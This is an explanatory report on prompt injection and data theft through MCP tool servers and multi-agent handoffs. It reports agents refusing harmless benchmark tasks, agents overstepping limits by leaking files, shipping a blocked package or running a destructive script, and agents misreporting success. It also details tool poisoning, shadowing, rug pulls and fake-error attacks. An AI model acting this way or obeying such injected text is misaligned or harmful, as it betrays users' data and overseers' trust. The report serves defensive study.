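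Restricting a tool may not block every route by which data can leave a system. Anthropic had limited the web-fetching tool in Claude's chat product to addresses that the user had typed or that a companion tool had returned, so the model couldn't compose an address containing private data (Willison, 2026). But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul, who found the gap, built a site with a separate link for each letter, so that the model's choice of links spelled out what it knew about the user. Willison reports that the user's name, home city and employer were extracted in the test. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

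The condition applies only to data theft. If an agent can delete files or run commands, untrusted content can lead it to do harm even without an outbound channel. Data theft is possible when an agent meets all three parts of the condition, but how often attacks succeed depends on the model and the host.

### Counting the paths

Counting combinations of the same three parts shows how much a new component adds. A source is anything that brings in untrusted text, a store is anything that holds private data, and an exit is anything that can send data out. A path is one source, one store and one exit, so an assistant with 3 sources, 4 stores and 3 exits has 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 paths.

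Now suppose the user adds an email server. It brings in messages from strangers, holds private correspondence and can send mail, so it is a source, a store and an exit. The assistant now has 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 paths, 44 of them new. Only one of the new paths lies entirely within the email server, and the other 43 run through at least one component that was already there. A thorough test of the email server by itself, even with a model attached, would miss those 43.

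Closing exits is an effective repair because the number of paths is multiplied by the number of exits. Removing one of the four exits eliminates 20 paths, and removing all four eliminates every path, however many sources and stores remain.

The count will include some impractical paths, such as those from a store that holds nothing of interest or to an exit that accepts only a number. It will also miss some paths. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes one in Anthropic's Slack server. When the agent posted a message with a link, Slack could request the linked page to build a preview, and the address could carry stolen data to the attacker. Someone listing this tool's exits would probably have written "posts to Slack channels" and missed the open internet. The count also leaves out the order of calls and any path that needs two stores, so it is more useful for measuring growth than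 as a list of tests, and testing every path would be expensive anyway.

### Where the 92% figure comes from

The best-known estimate of how risk grows with the number of servers comes from Pynt (2025), which sells API security software. In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, its chief security scientist, Golan Yosef, rated 281 popular setups from public documentation and open-source agent frameworks. He counted a server as high-risk if it both exposed a sensitive capability, such as file operations, and processed input from an untrusted source, such as email or web pages.

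According to Pynt, 72% of the servers exposed a sensitive capability, 13% accepted untrusted input and 9% did both. Pynt puts the risk at 9% for one server, 36% for two and 52% for three, and its *State of MCP Security* gives 92% for ten. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, gives 71% for five and notes that Yosef did not disclose the formula.

The chance that at least one server is high-risk doesn't cover the case that Pynt's study is about, in which one server brings in the hostile text and another has the dangerous capability. If each of n servers is independently high-risk with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is only 61% for ten servers when p = 9%.

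A different formula reproduces the published figures. Suppose the three percentages describe separate groups: 72% of servers have only a sensitive capability, 13% have only untrusted input, 9% have both, and the remaining 6% have neither. Then 78% of servers (72 + 6) accept no untrusted input, and 19% (13 + 6) have no sensitive capability. The chance that n servers drawn at random include both traits somewhere among them is

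```text
1 − 0.78^n − 0.19^n + 0.06^n
```

The last term adds back the draws in which every server has neither trait, because the middle two terms both subtract them. The formula gives 9% for one server by construction, and it matches Pynt's other four figures to the nearest percentage point. A coincidence seems unlikely, though the match doesn't prove that Yosef used this formula.

| Servers | Pynt's figure | At least one high-risk server: 1 − (1 − 0.09)^n | Both traits present, separate groups | Both traits present, overlapping groups |
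|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 92% | 75% |

The last column matters because Pynt reports that 72% of servers had "at least one sensitive capability" and that 9% combined both traits. Taken literally, this means that the 72% and the 13% that accept untrusted input each include the 9%. Then 87% of servers accept no untrusted input, and the result for ten servers falls to 75%. Either Pynt's description of its percentages is inaccurate or its figures for combinations of servers are too high.

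Both versions support Pynt's qualitative claim. Two servers are more likely to have both traits between them than to include a high-risk server, and the difference comes entirely from pairs in which neither server is high-risk alone. For someone with two to seven servers, the typical range in Zuplo's survey, the chance of having both traits runs from 36% to 82% with separate groups, or from 22% to 62% with overlapping ones.

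None of these numbers is a probability of being attacked. The calculation assumes that people pick servers at random, but real users choose tools that work together. Someone who wants a research assistant may well choose both a web reader and a file reader. The calculation also leaves out which model the agent runs, whether the host asks for approval, and whether anyone tries an attack. Pynt labels the same figures "high-risk" on one page and "exploitation risk" on another. VentureBeat reported them as a "92% probability of exploitation" and wrote that the threat grows exponentially, although the increases get smaller, with the second server adding 27 percentage points and the last five together adding 21.

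An experiment by Yosef shows that two servers with no known flaws can together allow an attack, though getting the attack to work can take repeated attempts. He connected Claude Desktop to a Gmail server and to a server that runs commands on the user's computer. He then sent an email meant to make the agent run code, but Claude warned him that it was probably phishing. Yosef had Claude analyse each failure and write a new version of the email, which he tried in a fresh session, until one worked. He doesn't report how many attempts this took, so a success rate can't be calculated.

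### Is this just prompt injection?

A sceptic could say that all of this is just ordinary prompt injection, and Willison classes the three-part condition as an example of it. The model is also a component, and it isn't safe alone, because text from strangers can steer it, as developers have known for years. If the model never followed such text, the attack on the two-server assistant would fail even with the same servers and host.

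This is right about the cause of these attacks, but it doesn't account for the harm. In the earlier supplier example, the injected sentence produced a flattering phrase in a summary. With the file server connected, a similar sentence can expose the user's notes. The model is equally easy to steer in both cases, but the harm depends on the tools connected to it. Testing the model alone can therefore show how often it follows injected instructions, but not whether that rate is acceptable. A 1% failure rate may be tolerable for an assistant that only writes summaries, but not for one that can run commands, especially if an attacker can keep trying, as Yosef did.

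The label also affects who tries to fix the problem. People who see it only as a model weakness will tend to wait for better models, while a user who looks at the combination can disconnect a tool today.

Some composition failures involve no injection. Suppose the notes in `suppliers.txt` record a confidential discount, and the user asks whether it is a good deal. The model might search a price-comparison site with the supplier's name and the discount in the web address, which would reveal the discount to the site's operator. This can happen even when no page contains hostile instructions and the model is trying to help. Zheng and colleagues likewise distinguish failures in which untrusted text causes an action from failures of consent, delegated authority and record-keeping. In some of their combined models, two protocols have different rules about what a user must approve, and the software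 that connects them resolves the difference without notifying anyone.

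## How can one MCP server change what an agent does with the others?

A server can affect the others through the model's context, without exchanging messages with them. Suppose the user of the two-server assistant adds a third server that converts currencies. The currency server can't open the project folder or see which pages the assistant fetches. But if one of its tool descriptions contains a rule about `fetch` or `read_file`, the model may follow it.

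Researchers have demonstrated four ways to redirect an agent's tools with text of this kind. Tool poisoning, tool shadowing and changing a tool's definition after approval all require a hostile server, but the fourth, putting instructions in tool results, can work even if nobody has tampered with any server.

### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means placing hidden instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents. The company wrote a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Besides the two numbers, the tool accepted a side note as a third parameter. The tool's description contained an instruction to read Cursor's MCP configuration file and the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers, and to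 put both in the note. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the files and sent their contents to the tool's server along with the two numbers.

The attacker's text entered the context with the tool list, before the agent started on the sum. The server couldn't open the files itself, so the attack relied on the access the user had given the agent. A functional test of the tool would have missed the problem, because the tool returned the right sum. Cursor showed the user an approval dialog for the call, but the dialog left out part of the arguments, including the key.

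### Tool shadowing

In tool shadowing, a tool description from one server changes how the model uses another server's tools. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server that offered a tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description included a false technical reason for sending all email to the attacker's address. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, the agent sent the message to the attacker. The changed recipient appeared only in the arguments of the tool call.

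Here the attacker used the email server's access to the user's account. The email server received a well-formed request with valid credentials, so the request passed its checks. The adding tool never ran, so an auditor searching the log for calls to unfamiliar servers would have found none. Sandboxing the malicious server wouldn't have helped either, because it only supplied a description.

A host can't simply reject every description that mentions another tool, because many harmless ones do. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tried a simple scanner that flags instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine just recommended a related tool. The scanner missed instructions phrased as a policy, written in another language or delivered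 outside the description.

### A definition that changes after approval

Some hosts show the user a tool's description at installation and ask for approval. A server can send a harmless description then and a different one later, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull". The best-known demonstration, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), combines a rug pull with shadowing.

The agent had access to a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to an attacker's server, whose only tool supplied a random fact of the day. The user approved this tool while its description was harmless. The second time the attacker's server started, it sent a new description with a rule that the agent had to address every message sent with WhatsApp's send-message tool to a certain number and include the chats it had already loaded. The next time the user sent a message, the agent passed the chat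 history to the attacker through the user's own account, without needing to call the fact tool.

The user still had to confirm the outgoing message, but this check was weak too. Cursor's confirmation dialog showed a phone number instead of a contact's name, and the message looked like a short greeting. The rest of the message was far to the right, after a long run of spaces, and the dialog didn't make it obvious that there was more.

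Approval at installation didn't stop the attack because the server later replaced the approved description, and hosts at the time didn't report such changes. Invariant Labs recommended that hosts store a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved description and check later descriptions against it. This takes little effort, but Shaikh and Montaruli found no such check in any of the frameworks whose code they examined in 2026, including LangChain and CrewAI. MCP's optional notification of changed tools can't replace this check, because a hostile server can choose not to send it. The check also covers only the description, so whoever runs a remote server can still change what a tool does without changing the text.

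### Instructions in tool results

Invariant Labs later repeated the WhatsApp experiment without a malicious server. The attacker only had to know the user's phone number and send a message. When the agent listed recent chats, the message entered its context as part of the result, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. Snyk's hidden paragraph entered the agent's context the same way, but from a web page.

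The attack used only the permissions of the trusted WhatsApp server, which worked as intended. Vetting servers before installation wouldn't have prevented it, and neither would checking a hash of the tool descriptions, since none of them changed. Checking the result against a schema wouldn't help much either, just as it wouldn't with a web page.

Invariant Labs found it somewhat harder to attack through a chat message than through a tool description. Its earlier text worked as a chat message only after the researchers made it look like the end of one record in the list. They suggest that developers may have trained models to give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, but they didn't test this.

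A complete leak of this kind usually needs tools from more than one server. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 servers and found tools that bring in outside text in 121, tools that read private data in 149, and tools that send data over the network in 89. Only two servers had all three. (The paper also reports that 370 servers had at least one such tool, but the three counts add up to only 359, so one of the figures is probably slightly off.) Checking each server separately for all three capabilities would therefore have flagged only two, although hundreds had at least one.

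Poisoned descriptions seem to have been rare in public directories in 2025. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) scanned about 31,000 tools, including some duplicates, from four directories and found suspicious descriptions on at most 18 servers. Most were proofs of concept. Five were apparently harmless servers whose descriptions directly invoked other tools, so a developer can cause a mild form of shadowing by accident. However, a scan like this can't detect a server that changes its description later, and it doesn't cover hostile text in tool results.

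### What the servers' credentials allow

Most MCP servers act on another service, such as an email account or a code repository, and need a credential for it. If an attacker steers the model into using a server, the credential's permissions largely determine how much damage the attacker can do. If an email server's token allows reading, sending and deleting, the attacker can do all three. A server that can only save drafts couldn't have sent the redirected emails in Invariant Labs' experiment.

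Many of these credentials are fixed strings, such as API keys and personal access tokens. They usually work for anyone who holds them until they expire or the owner revokes them, and they often grant much more access than the task needs. OAuth is safer because the user approves a limited set of permissions and the service issues a short-lived token for them. MCP added OAuth 2.1 in March 2025, but Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many services people want to connect don't support it. MCP servers for those services still need long-lived API keys.

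*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) estimates how common static credentials are. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells credential management. He collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify each one from its README, the introductory page developers write for users.

| Credentials | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| API keys or access tokens | 53% |
| OAuth | 8.5% |
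| Some credential, type unclear | 26.4% |
| None | About 12% |

Among servers that need a credential, about 60% therefore use a static one and 10% use OAuth. Static credentials would still be more common even if every unclear case were OAuth, so the main finding is fairly robust. The exact percentages are less reliable, because a README can be out of date and nobody checked the classifications against the code. The sample also favoured popular repositories, and it probably contains fewer than 5,205 real servers. Skverer says about 30% of the downloaded repositories weren't real servers, and he estimates that the sample covers about 19% of some 20,000 real servers, which would be 3,800.

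Skverer also reports that 79% of the API keys reach the server through environment variables, settings that a program receives when it starts. This isn't necessarily insecure, and Astrix's own remedy, a program that takes keys from an encrypted vault, also passes them on as environment variables. The bigger danger is the configuration file in which users often store the keys as plain text. The poisoned adding tool obtained such a file, Cursor's MCP configuration. By reading this file, one hostile server can collect the credentials of all the others, and the attacker can then use them directly, without the agent.

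Some servers may need no credential from the caller. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers in which about 41% had no authentication.

Passing tokens between services causes a different problem. Suppose a host logs in to a remote calendar server with a token, and that server forwards the same token to the company's calendar database. The database can't distinguish the server from the user, so it can't apply stricter limits to the server, and its log records every action as the user's. If other services accept the token too, anyone who steals it from one of them can use it at the rest. The MCP specification prohibits this. A server must accept only tokens issued for it and use a separate token for any service it calls.

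This rule applies to servers, but the model can also pass credentials along. If the model reads a key in a configuration file, for example, injected text can lead it to copy the key into the arguments of another server's tool. The specification's token rules don't cover this, because the receiving server gets the key as text in an ordinary parameter.

### How the benchmarks of 2025 tested this

Several research groups have measured the attack success rate of such attacks, which is the share of test attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. The rates are hard to compare because the groups defined success very differently and connected very different numbers of servers.

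*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) draws on 45 real servers with 353 tools. Each of its 1,348 test cases (1,312 in an earlier version) pairs a harmless user request with a poisoned tool. The model received the poisoned tool's description together with the real tools of one server, as if the user had connected a trusted server and a hostile one, and the researchers recorded which tool call the model requested. An attack counted as successful only if the model requested a legitimate tool for the harmful action, so nearly all of these attacks are shadowing in a broad sense.

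The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, the highest rate for any model. The most effective kind of attack changed one parameter of a call that the user wanted, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, and worked 46.7% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in less than 3% of cases.

Wang and colleagues also took attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that places malicious instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning enabled, these attacks worked 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for tool descriptions. The InjecAgent attacks contain only a command, while those written for descriptions also specify when to act and give a reason. A model that passes a test of attacks in tool results may therefore still fail against attacks in tool descriptions.

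*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) actually ran the tools and checked whether the attack had changed the agent's workspace. It combined 12 attack types, 405 attack tools and 65 user tasks into 2,000 cases. The average attack success rate across ten models was 40.35%. The most effective attack, with a 76.5% success rate, used a tool with an unnecessary parameter, such as the name of the agent's model, which the agent usually filled in.

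Only two of the seven combinations Zhang and colleagues tested have averages that support their conclusion that combined attacks reinforce each other. Putting hostile text in both a tool's description and its response worked better than putting it in only one of them. The other five combinations did worse than the plain attack they contained. There, the agent first had to choose the attacker's tool over a benign one, or follow a redirection to it, and it often didn't. Testing an attacker's tool without competing tools therefore probably overstates its danger in a real setup.

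*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on longer tasks, such as financial analysis and repository management, using real servers. Some tasks required several servers. Each of the 245 tasks included one attack, and the attacks succeeded between 29.80% and 48.16% of the time, depending on the model. About a quarter of the attacks came from the user's side or a compromised host rather than a server. Host attacks worked 82% of the time, which raises the overall rates, but they require an attacker who already controls the host's messages. Poisoned tool descriptions worked 71% of the time when they redirected the agent to a different tool and 19% of the time otherwise.

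| Benchmark | What the agent has available | What counts as success | Success rates by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One real server's tools and one poisoned tool, in a single prompt | The model requests the harmful call | 5.1% to 72.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two benign servers and the attack tools, plus the task's own benign tools in some cases | The attacker's goal shows in the workspace | 19.7% to 60.9% |
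| Zong and colleagues | The real servers for the task, sometimes several | A detector finds the attack's effect in the record of the run | 29.8% to 48.2% |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | One legitimate and one malicious server | The agent sends the harmful call, or the attacker's address receives a request | 0.4% to 49.7% |

Wang and colleagues test one real server at a time and simulate the hostile one, while the other studies connect several servers in at least some cases. None of the studies varies the number of servers to measure how risk grows, so they can't confirm or refute Pynt's estimates. Most of the cases also include a hostile tool. The closest match to the two-server assistant is Zhang and colleagues' test of retrieval injection, in which every tool is benign and only the retrieved text is hostile. The injection succeeded 20% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 0% for five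 of the ten models to 75% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Attack success rates for the same model can vary widely between benchmarks. Attacks on Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in 31% of Zong and colleagues' cases and 53% of Zhang and colleagues' cases. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), which ran 32 cases five times each, reports rates of 82% to 98% for the same model on command execution, code injection and leaks of sensitive information. The agent also completed the user's own task in at least 81% of those runs, so many users would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

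### Do stronger models resist better?

The 2025 benchmarks mostly suggested that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack. Wang and colleagues found that turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Zong and colleagues found that models which completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks, although the correlation was moderate (r = −0.57 over 13 models). A likely reason is that carrying out an attack takes skill, so a weak model may fail to follow a hostile instruction because it can't find the right file or fill in the parameters.

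Results from 2026 are more favourable for some developers' models. In July, Shaikh and Montaruli of the monitoring company Dynatrace tested 18 models. The agent had a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, much like the two-server assistant, and a malicious server with poisoned tools. The researchers planted a secret in the workspace and monitored the address the attacks tried to send it to. They ran 45 scenarios through 11 frameworks and through OpenAI's API without a framework.

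Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid runs, but the rate varied widely by model. It was 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.9% for its successor, Claude Sonnet 5. It was 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, or two successes in 465 runs. Opus 4.8 also refused explicitly 223 times and cited the poisoned description, a sharp change from the refusal rates in MCPTox a year earlier. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 12.4%. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3, and Amazon Nova Pro had the highest rate at 49.7%. Being newer or larger doesn't by itself make a model resistant, and the developer's training probably matters more.

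A low rate can also have other causes. DeepSeek-R1's rate was only 3.6% in this test, compared with 70.9% in MCPTox. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each model completes the same tasks without an attack, so R1 may have resisted the attacks or just been bad at using these tools. All models also faced the same published attack techniques, which some developers may have used in training. Recognising an attack doesn't always stop it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

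The choice of framework mattered much less. Eight frameworks and the plain API had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2, a community version of AutoGen, had a rate of 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call, not because it detected anything. For five other frameworks, including LangChain, the researchers' code merged the two tool lists and kept the malicious version when names clashed, because the frameworks' adapters would otherwise have failed or dropped one tool. Some of these frameworks may therefore offer a little accidental protection in ordinary use, which the test removed.

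Better judgment about wording also doesn't protect a model against every attack. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested WebMCP, a related proposal that lets web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were less susceptible than the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to most attacks that relied on a tool's wording. The success rate of one type fell from 35% to 17%. Attacks that exploited the protocol still worked 94% to 100% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference for GPT-5. Fake user messages in tool results worked 0.33% of the time, but adding an unnecessary parameter to a tool, which requires no suspicious command, worked 98.75% of the time.

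Low rates add up over repeated attempts. At 1.5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 78%, and at 0.4% it would be 33%. Real attempts aren't independent. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their entire test, 93.5% of the combinations had the same outcome, so resending the same text usually achieves little. But an attacker can rewrite the text after each failure, as Yosef did, and a fixed set of published attacks can't measure how many rewrites a model would withstand.

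## What new risks arise when agents pass work to each other?

Splitting an assistant into several agents gives injected text another way to become an instruction. One agent reads a web page and reports on it, and the next agent receives that report as part of its task. An attacker can use this handoff to redirect the workflow or use a later agent's permissions. Ordinary mistakes spread the same way.

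### How a report becomes an instruction

Suppose a developer rebuilds the two-server assistant as three agents. The planner talks to the user, and its only tool is calling the other two agents. The researcher has `fetch`. The executor has `read_file` and a tool for sending email. The user wants the assistant to compare the supplier's prices with the notes in `suppliers.txt` and email the result to a colleague.

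The planner asks the researcher for the prices. The supplier's page states that quotes are valid only if the customer's current terms are on file at a certain email address. The researcher mentions this in its report, as a careful person might. The planner then tells the executor to compare the prices with the notes, email the summary to the colleague, and send the current terms to the supplier so that the quote is valid. The executor has never seen the web page. It treats the planner as its user, and it is meant to have both tools it calls.

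| Agent | Untrusted text | Private data | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Only in the researcher's report | Only in the executor's report | None of its own |
| Researcher | Web pages | None | Web addresses |
| Executor | None directly | Project folder | Email |

The assembled system meets all three parts of Willison's condition for data theft, but no agent in the table does so with its own tools alone, so checking each agent's tools separately would pass all three agents.

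A single agent usually gives more weight to text marked as the user's than to tool results, but delegation can erase that distinction. For example, a researcher agent may receive a page as a tool result and pass its content to an executor agent, which receives it as a request from the user. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this "boundary laundering".

Each framework passes the text between agents differently. LangGraph carries the report and the planner's task in fields of the shared state. Many applications keep all messages in a single field that every node adds to, so the executor's model may receive the report itself, and perhaps the raw page too. The state doesn't record which words came from an outside source unless the developer adds a field for that.

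In CrewAI, an agent with permission to delegate gets a tool for assigning work to a coworker. The tool takes the coworker's name, the task and some background, all as free text. CrewAI builds a new task from them, so whatever the planner copied from the report becomes part of the executor's task. In an AutoGen group chat, the executor reads the report directly. Any model that selects the next speaker also reads it, so the page can influence which agent acts next.

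### Redirecting the workflow

The best-known attack on handoffs between agents comes from Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, another open-source framework, with settings close to the defaults. The systems could run code and read files or web pages.

In the simplest version, the user asks the system to show the contents of a file. The file contains what looks like a permission error, with a note that the file must be run before it can be read. The file-reading agent reports this as its result. The orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, then tells the code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

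The attack relies on the orchestrator treating status reports differently from content. An orchestrator has to respond to errors to recover from failed steps. Triedman and colleagues made the hostile text look like an error, so the orchestrator treated it as information about the task's progress.

In the web version, a web page led the system to download the harmful file. Each figure below covers 60 runs, ten for each combination of two wordings of the user's request and three styles of fake error.

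| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, round robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues report averages of 45% to 64% across models. Plain averages of the AutoGen rows would be higher, between 67% and 77%, so the researchers may have weighted the runs differently. The round-robin row is the most surprising because its agents take turns in a fixed order. This didn't help, since each agent still read the others' messages and decided what to do on its turn. A LangGraph workflow that fixes the tool calls themselves would be harder to redirect.

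Testing the models separately would have given a misleading result. When the researchers directly asked the systems to run malicious code, those using GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. In one CrewAI run, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file agent wrote some, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent then executed it.

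Triedman and colleagues distinguish their attack from prompt injection because three older injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. That is weak evidence that the agents resist injection in general, and the fake error is itself untrusted text that a model treats as an instruction. The newer finding is that an attacker can target the system's orchestration decisions. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), a threat model for multi-agent systems, lists other ways an attacker could influence these decisions, including routing sensitive work to an agent without the necessary safeguards, corrupting the step that combines results, and stopping the orchestrator from ending a compromised run.

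All four models in these experiments date from 2024. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer ones in October 2026 on MultiAgentDojo, a version of the AgentDojo benchmark in which an orchestrator assigns work to two to four specialised agents. They ran each model on 949 cases that contained an injected instruction. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5.

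This is a large improvement, but the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking the zero to mean immunity. They cite a large test in which attackers adapted their text and every frontier model failed at least sometimes. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks when no attack was present, possibly because it recognised the benchmark's style. Its low rate may therefore come partly from refusing tasks whether or not they contained an attack.

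The main experiment shows that the problem can remain even when every agent has a strong defence. CaMeL, a design for protecting a single agent, splits the agent's work between two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a program that determines which tools can run. The other processes untrusted text but has no tools, so a hostile web page can't add a tool call to the program.

Peters-Gill and colleagues gave this protection to an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2. The user asked for a Slack message to a colleague summarizing job applicants, and the database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator's and database agent's programs were identical to those in a run without the attack. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the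 whole message as its user's request and added a second step to its own program, an email to the outsider.

The experiment left out CaMeL's optional rules on where data may go. Such a rule might have blocked the email, although the notification agent had no record that the summary came from a database. On the benchmark, protecting each agent separately reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Attacks still succeeded in about nine of 4,745 runs, all against the two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each of these runs, untrusted text had passed from one agent to another, which treated it as an instruction.

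### Borrowed permissions

An agent that can delegate tasks can cause actions it has no permission to take itself. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes the basic case, in which agent A has no access to a sensitive MCP tool and sends a harmless-sounding task to agent B, which has the credentials. B then acts as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

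The effect grows with each further delegation. If the researcher can delegate to the planner and the planner to the executor, the researcher can in effect read the project folder and send email, even though its own tool list contains only `fetch`. Its effective permissions include those of every agent it can reach, directly or through others. Adding a payment tool to the executor would in effect let the researcher make payments, without any change to the researcher itself. If one of the agents belongs to another company and connects through A2A, the developer may not be able to see how far the chain goes.

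MCP's rule against passing tokens on doesn't prevent this, because the agents pass requests to each other and each agent uses its own valid token. The email server's log would record only that the executor sent a message. To reconstruct the incident, an investigator would need to know how the text travelled and which agent authorized which other agent to act. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats these as separate records and argues that a diagnosis needs both.

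Ordinary access control can fail in the same way. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built an orchestrator with a database agent and a notification agent. The database had a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers. When a user without the right privileges asked a question, the database agent couldn't open the private table or even learn that it existed, so an attacker couldn't get the numbers by asking for them.

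Instead, the attacker put hostile text in the public table and waited for a privileged user to ask something harmless, such as which department a colleague worked in. The database agent read the text with that user's privileges, fetched the private numbers, and returned them with a request to forward them. The orchestrator passed the request to the notification agent, which emailed the numbers to the attacker. The access control worked as designed at every step, because the user had the right to see the data.

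Naik and colleagues tested each of five models 3,000 times, using two versions of ten attack texts, five user questions, three database sizes and ten repeats. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 leaked data under at least one attack. This is a low bar for calling a model vulnerable, because it takes only one success among many attempts. The attacks worked even when the attacker didn't know how the database was organised.

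Delegation can also change the limits on a task even when there is no attacker. In tests by Salesforce researchers, agents dropped, narrowed or widened conditions such as price ceilings, renewal caps and approval requirements when they passed work on. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, also found agents acting on expired approvals. In one type of scenario, a security agent replied "BLOCK" about a malicious software package, but the release agent shipped it anyway. The security agent could not enforce its verdict because it was only a message.

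An orchestrator may also trust another agent because of its name. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for help freeing disk space with an installed cleaning script. The script contained destructive commands, but the orchestrator read only its description. It delegated the whole job to an agent that was labelled as a frontier model but was really the weaker Minimax-M2.5. That agent read the script, ran it and reported 476 MB recovered. The orchestrator accepted the report without asking any other agent to check it.

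### Errors that later agents accept

Now suppose the supplier's page contains nothing deceptive, but the researcher misreads a price per hundred units as a price per unit. The planner receives a plain statement that the supplier has become a hundred times more expensive, so it asks the executor to email the colleague and recommend cancelling the order. The colleague receives a business recommendation based on a misread unit, with no indication that the figure was uncertain.

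*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the standard study of such failures, examines why systems with several agents often did little better than single agents on popular benchmarks. Six expert annotators helped the researchers examine seven frameworks on more than 200 tasks, and a later version of the dataset contains over 1,600 recorded runs. The researchers identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Design problems were the largest group. Roughly a third of the failures involved misalignment between agents, for example when one agent ignored what another had told it.

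Cemri and colleagues used a language model to label runs at this scale. It agreed with the experts 94% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, which is fairly good agreement after correcting for chance. But a failure in this study usually means that the system didn't finish its task, which is often harmless, so the study's figures don't measure how often such systems do damage.

The categories also miss much of what goes wrong when people build and maintain these systems. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures reported on GitHub and found that 63% had no counterpart among the 14 kinds. A closer look at 50 of them gave a figure of 78%. The two methods gave the same result for only 36 of the 50, so the exact share is uncertain. All 14 kinds had a match in the newer, larger list, though the older list distinguished more finely between coordination failures.

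Shekkizhar and colleagues provide the best evidence on current models. They recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, using Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation, kept its files in its own container, and could reach the others only through messages. In some scenarios, an agent had private instructions to mislead the others, but there was no outside attacker.

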